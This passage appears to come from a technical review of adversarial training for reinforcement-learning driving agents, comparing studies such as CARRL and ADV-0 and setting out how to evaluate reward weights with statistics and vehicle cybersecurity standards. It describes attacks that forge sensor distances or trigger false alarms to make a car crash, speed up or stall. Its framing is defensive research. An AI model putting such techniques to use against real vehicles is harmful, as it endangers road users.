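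The two results may not conflict. Fan and colleagues' reward contains only speed and collisions, so a zero-sum attacker can lower it only by causing collisions or slowing the car. The ADV-0 reward also covers leaving the road, which is worth training against. Training against an attacker that tries to stop the car is also worthwhile if the designer regards a car stranded in a motorway lane as a security failure.

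Training can also suffer when the attacker is too strong. The agent learned less when ADV-0 always used the most damaging attack it could find than when it chose among damaging attacks with some randomness. With too much randomness, the attacks became too mild for the agent to learn much from them.

Training against these attacks changed how the agent drove as well as how often it crashed. On difficult scenes from real traffic recordings, with other vehicles reacting to the car, agents trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 90% for agents trained on ordinary recorded traffic. Their average jerk was also lower, at 1.7 m/s³ compared with 2.8 m/s³. The reward has no comfort term, so the smoother ride probably comes from braking earlier. Designers may therefore be able to improve comfort somewhat by training agents in more difficult traffic.

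The paper also proves a limit on how much worse the agent could do in real traffic than against the attacker. With a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is about

140 × V × √D

where V is the largest possible return and D measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from normal traffic. The paper reports a drift of 0.27 after two million training steps, which would allow a loss of about 73 times V. The agent could never lose that much anyway, so the guarantee has no practical force.

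### Five attacked steps in a left turn

Wei and colleagues kept the left turn, the reward and the crash-only attacker, but let the attacker act in at most five steps of a 30-step episode. The physical effect of a given ε depends on how the researchers scaled the observation. If they scaled distances of up to 200 metres to between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.05 could make a vehicle appear 10 metres nearer or farther than it is.

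When the attacker's budget is small, the agent sees few attacked steps to learn from. Wei and colleagues therefore store attacked and clean steps separately and draw half of each training batch from each store. If the attacker uses its whole budget in a full-length episode, attacked steps make up a sixth of the driving but half of the training, so each one counts five times as much as a clean step. This share works rather like a weight on security, although it is not part of the reward. The researchers list only one value for it, 50%.

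Like Fan and colleagues, they use a multiplier to keep the agent's response consistent under perturbation. They apply this constraint only to attacked steps, because the agent's observations are accurate on the others.

The researchers call the complete method CARRL. This table gives the percentage of turns that each agent completed without a crash, and its average speed in clean conditions:

| Agent | Clean | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Clean speed |
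|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 10.0% | 12.97 m/s |
| SAC | 89.2% | 43.0% | 12.8% | 9.2% | 12.81 m/s |
| SAC with a constraint multiplier | 96.3% | 68.0% | 48.2% | 38.7% | 12.68 m/s |
| DARRL | 81.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 34.8% | 12.73 m/s |
| CARRL | 100% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 61.3% | 10.98 m/s |

PPO and CARRL both completed every turn without attacks, so a test under those conditions would have shown only a difference in speed. At an ε of 0.05, PPO failed in seven turns out of eight, while CARRL failed in fewer than one in twenty. CARRL also kept a clear lead in lighter and heavier traffic than it had trained in. In heavy traffic, it still completed more than half its turns at an ε of 0.07.

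CARRL drives 15% slower than PPO, even when nobody is attacking. The consistency constraint may be one reason. Under the earlier rule of a two-second gap plus 5 metres, a car 25 metres behind another should drive at 10 metres per second, and a car 35 metres behind should drive at 15. If an attacker can make either distance look like the other, an agent that must act the same in both cases can only be safe by driving at 10, which is slower than necessary when the gap really is 35 metres.

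Slower driving might explain part of the result. Wei and colleagues did not test an ordinary agent with its speed limited to 11 metres per second, which would have shown how much protection comes from slowness alone. Some robustness is possible without much slowing, since Fan and colleagues' agent completed 87% of its turns under attack at an ε of 0.05 and drove at 12.6 metres per second in clean conditions. The ADV-0 researchers found a similar, small drawback when they retrained PlanTF, a program that plans a car's path. Its average collision penalty fell from 2.85 points to 0.89, while its penalty for straying from a target speed rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

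Wei and colleagues also removed the budget and let the attacker act at every step. They compared CARRL with a version trained against constant attacks. CARRL's collision rate was 26.8% lower, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. If both figures are percentage points, the share of episodes that ended with neither a crash nor an arrival must have been about 33 points higher for CARRL. In those episodes the car presumably slowed or stopped, which is better than crashing but would still help an attacker who wants to block a junction.

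The version trained against constant attacks did worse than CARRL in clean conditions and against the five-step attacker. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a lack of clean driving in its training. Training against the most persistent attacker is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice, because an agent that never trains on accurate data may not learn to use it.

Some of the published figures need checking. Wei and colleagues describe five training runs with 500 test episodes each, so any average over those 2,500 episodes would be a multiple of 0.04%, but PPO's 17.83% is not. At an ε of 0.07, CARRL succeeds in 61.33% of turns and crashes in 38.67%, while SAC with a multiplier succeeds in 38.67% and crashes in 61.33%, with the same variation between runs. This exact reversal may be a coincidence. Neither problem casts doubt on the large gap between CARRL and PPO, but both are reasons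 not to rely on small differences.

### Did a heavier collision weight help?

The closest evidence on how reward weights affect driving under attack comes from comparing two SAC agents, neither of which trained against an attacker. One learned from the plain reward, and the other also had a multiplier on collisions. The agent with the multiplier did better at every attack strength. At an ε of 0.05, it completed 48.2% of turns, compared with 12.8% for the other agent.

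This comparison is not enough to conclude that a heavier weight on collisions protects a car from attacks. The multiplier changes during training, so the result does not correspond to any one weight. The second agent also drove better in clean conditions, with a collision rate of 3.7% against 10.8%, so some of its advantage may be general skill. A controlled test would fix the weight at several values, keep everything else the same and put every agent through the same attacks.

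Fan and colleagues had already made the same comparison on the same left turn, and it came out the other way:

| Study | ε | SAC | SAC with a constraint multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 0.03 | 35.4% | 16.8% |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.05 | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Wei and colleagues | 0.03 | 43.0% | 68.0% |
| Wei and colleagues | 0.05 | 12.8% | 48.2% |

One difference is the attacker, which could act at every step in the first study but at only five steps in the second. Another is how well the agents drove when they weren't under attack. In Fan and colleagues' clean tests, SAC never crashed with or without the multiplier, and both versions drove at 13.1 metres per second. If the agent stopped crashing early in training, its multiplier could have fallen to zero and barely influenced the final policy. In Wei and colleagues' study the agent still crashed occasionally, so the multiplier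 may have stayed high enough to make the agent more cautious. Neither study tests this explanation. If it is right, a safety constraint adds little security once clean driving has become easy.

The results for ADV-0 allow a third comparison, this time with other vehicles as the attackers. These are average crash rates across five kinds of test traffic, four of them adversarial:

| Learning algorithm | Trained on ordinary traffic | Trained with ADV-0 |
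|---|---|---|
| PPO | 35.4% | 24.8% |
| PPO with a constraint multiplier | 32.3% | 23.6% |
| SAC | 31.6% | 22.5% |
| SAC with a constraint multiplier | 30.7% | 23.9% |

Training against the attacker lowered the crash rate by 7 to 11 percentage points. Adding a multiplier to put more emphasis on safety had a clearly smaller effect, changing the crash rate by at most 3 points and raising it slightly in one case. For PPO on ordinary traffic, the multiplier also cut the average share of the route completed from 65% to 58%.

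Together, the three studies do not show that putting more weight on collisions in the reward generally makes a car harder to attack. The one large improvement comes from a study with some questionable figures, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers found the opposite.

### When an attack makes danger look small

An attack can cause overconfident driving as well as erratic driving. *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, describes an attack that makes a hazardous situation look safe to the agent. In tests on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, the attack significantly impaired the agent's driving.

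The left-turn results show a similar pattern. PPO's success rate fell from 100% in clean conditions to 12.7% at an ε of 0.05, while its average speed rose from 12.97 to 13.44 metres per second. The higher speed raised its speed reward from 0.865 to 0.896 points per step, so an engineer who watched only that reward would have seen a slight improvement. Some of this rise may come from episodes that ended in a crash before the car would have slowed down. SAC with a multiplier instead slowed from 12.68 to 11.72 metres per second under the same attack.

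Rewards that favour progress are particularly vulnerable to false information. They train the agent to speed up whenever the road seems clear, so an attacker can make it speed up just by making the road seem clear when it isn't.

A larger collision weight gives some protection. Raising the weight tenfold can offset an attack that makes the crash risk look like a tenth of its true value. Suppose that pulling into a gap in traffic earns 0.1 points and a crash loses w points. The agent goes when its estimate of the crash risk is below 0.1 ÷ w. If w is 10, the cut-off is 1%, so an attack that makes a true risk of 5% look like 0.5% gets the agent to go. If w is 100, the cut-off is 0.1%, and the agent waits despite the attack.

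However, the second agent also rejects gaps with a true risk of 0.5% when nobody is attacking, so it will often wait where the first would go. If the attack hides the danger completely, the estimated risk is zero and changing the weight has no effect. A cost limit has the same weakness if the agent checks it against its own estimates.

The shape of the progress term may matter as much as its weight. If the reward is speed divided by maximum speed, an agent that wrongly judges the road to be clear can accelerate all the way to the maximum. If the term stops rising at a moderate target speed, the agent gains nothing by driving faster, however clear the road looks. This would limit the speed of a crash, though an attacker could still lure the car into a gap that is too small. None of these studies compares the two shapes under attack.

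The Waterloo thesis adds protection outside the reward with a *control barrier function*, a rule that checks throttle and brake commands against a safety condition and gently adjusts any that would violate it. During training, the agent also receives a penalty whenever the rule adjusts a command. Like the penalty on shield use in RAIL, this can discourage the agent from relying on its safety system. But forged distances can make the barrier function's check wrong, just as they can for the safety rules in a rulebook.

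### A safety mask and a real car

He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an agent against an attacker, combined this with a fixed set of safety rules, and tested the result in SUMO and on a real vehicle. The agent chooses among five actions: keep going, speed up, slow down, or change lane to the left or right. The attacker perturbs the agent's observations and how the simulated world responds to its actions. It tries to change the agent's decisions and lower the agent's expected return, with a weight α balancing the two aims.

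The game is zero-sum, so whatever the attacker gains by changing the agent's decisions counts against the agent. In simplified form, the agent maximises

driving reward − β(1 − α) × change in its decisions under perturbation + βα × expected return under the attack

The middle part works as a security term, though it isn't called one, because it scores how the agent behaves under attack, with a fixed weight. Fan et al. and Wei et al. pursue the same aim with a constraint, so they choose how much an attack may change the agent's behaviour instead of how heavily to penalise the change. An agent could satisfy either the penalty or the constraint perfectly by ignoring its observations, so both approaches need the driving reward to keep it responsive to them.

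The safety rules form a *mask* that sets the probability of a risky action to zero. The mask uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model proposed by Intel that calculates the minimum safe distance between two vehicles from their speeds and braking abilities. For instance, if the car ahead is too close, the agent cannot choose to speed up.

He and colleagues report that the complete method drastically reduced collisions and was also effective in experiments with a real vehicle. The other studies here tested their agents only in simulation. However, the mask blocks risky actions whatever the agent has learned, so a low collision count for the complete system is weak evidence that training against the attacker works on a real road.

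The mask also depends on accurate distances, and its published rules can stop the car from braking when it needs to. They block speeding up when the vehicle ahead is too close and slowing down when the vehicle behind is too close. If both are too close and neither neighbouring lane is free, the car can only hold its speed, even if the vehicle ahead is braking. A tailgater could cause this by accident, and an attacker could cause it by making a vehicle appear close behind when none is there. Giving the distance ahead priority over the distance behind would let the car brake in both cases.

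## Testing a combined reward before relying on it

A designer can test how a security weight changes a car's driving in five steps:

1. Fix the requirements before training.
2. Train agents that differ in one weight.
3. Test each agent in clean conditions, under the training attack, under unseen and adaptive attacks, and under false alarms.
4. Report every objective separately, with its uncertainty.
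5. Choose among the agents that meet the requirements.

### Before training

Requirements should use units that mean something outside the reward, such as collisions per drive. For example, a team might allow crashes in at most 1% of clean drives and 10% of drives under any attack. It might also require the car to reach its goal in at least 95% of clean drives and 85% of drives with false alarms. Real limits for clean driving would have to be much stricter. If the team sets the limits after seeing the results, it can pick limits that its favourite agent meets. The sanity checks by Knox and colleagues should also be done at this stage, because they need no training.

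In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) followed this principle when studying agents that search a small grid for a ball. A written plan listed every training run before its results existed. The main scores came from 64 new maps, which Reveron-Fonseca used only once, after fixing the analysis. A driving team could hold back a set of junctions and traffic patterns in the same way.

### One weight at a time

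The team should keep the ratios among the driving terms fixed and vary the ratio of driving to security. Making the weights add up to 1 each time helps, because the overall size of the reward can affect training. SAC, for instance, adds a bonus for varied actions, and a fixed bonus matters less when the rewards are larger.

The algorithm, training length, traffic, attack budget and random seeds should stay the same across ratios. Sharing seeds means that agents trained at different ratios start from the same networks. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that evaluations typically give each method independent seeds instead.

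One of the ratios should give security no weight, and the agent trained with it should still face the same attacks and receive the same belief as the others. The denial-of-service study lacks this comparison. Without it, the belief could account for an improvement that seems to come from the security term. Reveron-Fonseca describes a similar problem in a test of memory. An agent with memory beat one without by 25 percentage points, but the memory also let it count time steps, which was useful because its reward shrank as time passed. An agent without memory came within 3.3 points once it had a network of the same size and could see the time step.

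### Attacks made for each agent

An unseen attack is a type of attack that the agent did not meet in training. For example, if the agent trained with missing data, the team could test it with replayed data.

An attacker designs an *adaptive* attack for a particular agent and its defences. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, show why each agent needs its own attack. They trained 432 versions of one attacker, with different settings, against each of six defended agents that control simulated robots. The settings that produced the strongest attacks mostly differed from agent to agent. A team that tunes its attacker against one weight ratio and reuses it on the others will therefore probably make the others look safer than they are.

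The reward also depended on the type of attack. One defended agent controlling a walking robot earned 4,701 under the worst attack of one type but only 1,624 under the worst of another. On two of the three robots, the method with the highest reward when not attacked had the lowest reward under its worst attack.

Andam and colleagues used 2,328 trained attackers per agent, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Testing six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot. A smaller team could try several dozen random attacker settings against each agent. In one comparison, random searches of up to 56 settings never beat the full search, but the larger ones came closer to its strongest attacks. Because a competent attacker won't use an average attack, the team should report the worst result or the average of the worst 5%.

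Knowing about a defence does not always help the attacker. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022), attackers who knew about a detector lowered one agent's reward by a further 28%. But some other rewards rose, partly because fooling the detector and the policy together is harder than fooling the policy alone. The test should therefore keep the simpler attacks that target only the policy.

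If a car acts on its belief about whether it is under attack, an adaptive attacker can try to keep that belief low while forging data, or raise it with false alarms. A test of false alarms should therefore include random detector errors, an alarm that stays on because of a loose cable, and alarms that an attacker times for when a lorry is close behind.

### Why not compare total rewards?

Suppose two agents drive identically, each averaging 0.8 points per step for driving and 0.2 for security. If the first agent's reward uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its total is 0.74 points per step. If the second agent's reward uses equal weights, its total is 0.50. The first agent seems almost 50% better, but only because of the weights. Scoring agents with one shared set of weights doesn't solve the problem, because it favours the agent that trained on the most similar weights.

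The team should report the behaviour itself:

| Objective | What to report |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Share of drives, rate per kilometre and impact speed |
| Completion | Share of drives that reached the goal, and share that neither reached it nor crashed |
| Speed | Average in clean drives and during attacks |
| Missed attacks | Share of attacks without a response, and the delay before each response |
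| Needless mitigation | Share of clean drives with a mitigation action, and the time lost |

Demontis and colleagues also recommend measuring how well the car recovers after an attack begins and how responses such as a safe stop affect other traffic.

Needless mitigation deserves as much attention as missed attacks because clean drives are much more common. If one drive in 10,000 contains an attack and the car reacts needlessly in 1% of clean drives, there will be about 100 drives with a needless reaction for every drive with an attack.

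Abouelazm and colleagues come close to this kind of report in their test of a priority order. Besides collisions and route progress, they give separate average rewards for safety, risk and lane keeping, and all three were better than with the weighted sum at every traffic density. They give no figure for comfort, which they ranked lowest and where one would most expect a priority order to do worse.

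### What 500 test drives can show

If a car crashes in a share p of n independent drives, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a collision rate of 3.67% over 500 drives, this gives 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2.0% and 5.3%.

The formula fails when there are no collisions, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, one can ask how high the true rate could be if 500 drives without a crash still had a 5% chance of happening:

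(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

If an agent completes 500 test drives without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one crash in 167 drives, at 95% confidence. When a test has no crashes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of drives. By the same rule, a car would have to drive about 74,000 km without a crash to show that it crashes less often than human drivers in San Francisco, who average one crash per 24,800 km.

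Test drives need to be counted separately for each condition. If only a fifth of the 500 drives contain an attack, a car that never crashes in testing could still have a true crash rate of 3% in attacked drives.

Comparing two cars takes even more drives. If each car makes 500 drives and one crashes in 4% of them and the other in 6%, the difference is 2 points with a margin of error of 2.7, so it could be chance. The team would need about 1,900 drives per car for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. It may need fewer if both cars face the same traffic. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) takes this approach, testing every policy on the same 100 held-out episodes and averaging the per-episode differences.

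### Lucky and unlucky training runs

More test drives show more accurately how one trained agent drives, but the next agent trained with the same reward weights may drive differently. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which concerns language models, likewise treats test cases as repeated measurements of one trained policy rather than new training runs.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of a simulated robot that differed only in their random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the difference between the groups was statistically significant, although it was due only to chance.

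An average crash rate can hide large differences between training runs. In tests by Wei and colleagues, CARRL, their agent trained against an attacker, crashed in 3.67% of drives under attack at an ε of 0.03. SAC with a constraint multiplier had the same average crash rate in clean conditions, but the standard deviation between runs was 6.35 percentage points for SAC and 0.58 for CARRL.

The average collision rates for CARRL and SAC, like PPO's success rate, do not fit the five runs that the paper describes. If there were three runs, CARRL's figures fit collision rates of 3%, 4% and 4%, while SAC's fit only 0%, 0% and 11%. So two of the SAC agents apparently never crashed, and the third crashed far more often than any CARRL agent.

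Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual margin for an average over training runs:

t × standard deviation between runs ÷ √(number of runs)

At 95% confidence, t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. With three runs, the margin is 1.4 points for CARRL and 15.8 for SAC. SAC's range would extend well below zero. This suggests that three such uneven runs are too few for the formula, which assumes a roughly bell-shaped spread. A common alternative, the bootstrap, resamples the results many times. But *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrap intervals often miss the true value when there are few seeds.

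Reveron-Fonseca's analysis separates the sources of error. Leaving out the differences between maps, it becomes

variance of the average = (variance between runs + variance of one drive ÷ drives per run) ÷ number of runs

Suppose the average collision rate is 5% and the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. Three runs with 500 drives each give an average with a standard error of 1.8 points. Ten times as many drives per run reduce this only to 1.7, while twelve runs of 500 drives reduce it to 0.9.

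On the grid task, about ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a 5-point difference would take about forty. Judging only whether each agent had learned the task would have taken about a hundred pairs. Results may vary more or less in driving, so a team should estimate the variation from a few runs of its own. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to turn that estimate into a number of runs.

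Rare failures are harder to catch. Patterson and colleagues describe a learning algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs on a simple task. At that rate, ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such failure, and 59 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the *interquartile mean* for studies with few runs. It drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest, which makes comparisons more stable. Patterson and colleagues warn that it can discard real failures. The worst quarter matters most for a driving agent, so the team should also report the worst run.

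The team needs many training runs to show that a weight ratio produces safe cars, but to show that a particular car is safe, it needs many drives with that car's agent. These must be new drives that weren't used to choose the agent, because the best of ten agents on any test probably did better than the others partly by luck.

### An example grid

Suppose a team trains ten agents at each of three weight ratios and gives every agent 200 drives in each condition. The numbers in this table are hypothetical. Each cell gives the share of drives that ended in a collision, followed by the share that reached the goal.

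| Driving / security weight | Clean | Training attack | Worst unseen or adaptive attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.4% / 99% | 9% / 88% | 31% / 64% | 0.5% / 98% |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.5% / 98% | 4% / 90% | 8% / 81% | 0.8% / 91% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6% / 93% | 2% / 78% | 6% / 60% | 2.5% / 62% |

The agent must meet the requirements set before training. It may collide in at most 1% of clean drives and 10% of drives under any attack, and it must reach the goal in at least 95% of clean drives and 85% of false-alarm drives.

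The cars with a security weight of 0.1 do best in clean conditions, stay within the limit under the training attack, and fail only under the new attacks. The cars with a weight of 0.5 crash least under attack but fail both requirements for reaching the goal. A team that averaged the four collision rates would choose the cars with a weight of 0.5, because their average is 2.8%, against 3.3% for the middle ratio. It would then have a car that often stops because of false alarms.

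The middle ratio meets every limit, but its 8% collision rate under the worst attack is close to the 10% limit. If the ten agents' collision rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error is 1.4 points and the ratio passes. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the margin of error is 2.1 points, so the true average could be just over the limit and the team would have to train more agents. The team could also try weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which might let more cars reach their goal.

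After choosing a ratio, the team still has to pick one agent and test it on the held-out junctions. If no ratio had met the requirements, the team would next change the reward terms or the training attack. Relaxing the requirements would defeat the purpose of setting them first.

### What standards and approval rules require

Different road vehicle standards cover different hazards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as glare that blinds a camera, and excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers how to manage cybersecurity risks. Demontis and colleagues find it useful for identifying threats but say it does not address weaknesses specific to AI. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, including data quality and validation, but they describe it as mostly concerned with unintentional failures.

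UN Regulation 155 is binding in countries that apply it. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a manufacturer must run a certified cybersecurity management system and prove that each vehicle type is protected before it can be approved. Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet these requirements. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

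The Italian Type Approval Authority's guidelines (2022) provide for an on-site audit of the management system and for technical assessment and testing of the vehicle. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, British approval requires evidence that the manufacturer manages the risks its suppliers introduce, so a carmaker that buys its driving software cannot leave those risks to the supplier.

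Regulation 155, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 do not appear to set rules for a driving agent's reward. That is defensible, since the same reward weights can produce very different drivers. Evidence of how the car behaves is more useful to an approval authority, and a grid like the one above could form part of it. Simulator results would not be enough, because CARLA simplifies sensors and vehicle dynamics, as Demontis and colleagues point out. They recommend adding tests with real hardware and on real roads.

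They also name Waymo and Tesla among the companies that use reinforcement learning in their cars. Passengers would not learn from approval under Regulation 155 how such a company's training objective treats attacks. An operator could publish its requirements and test results for each condition without revealing the reward, though it might reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker.
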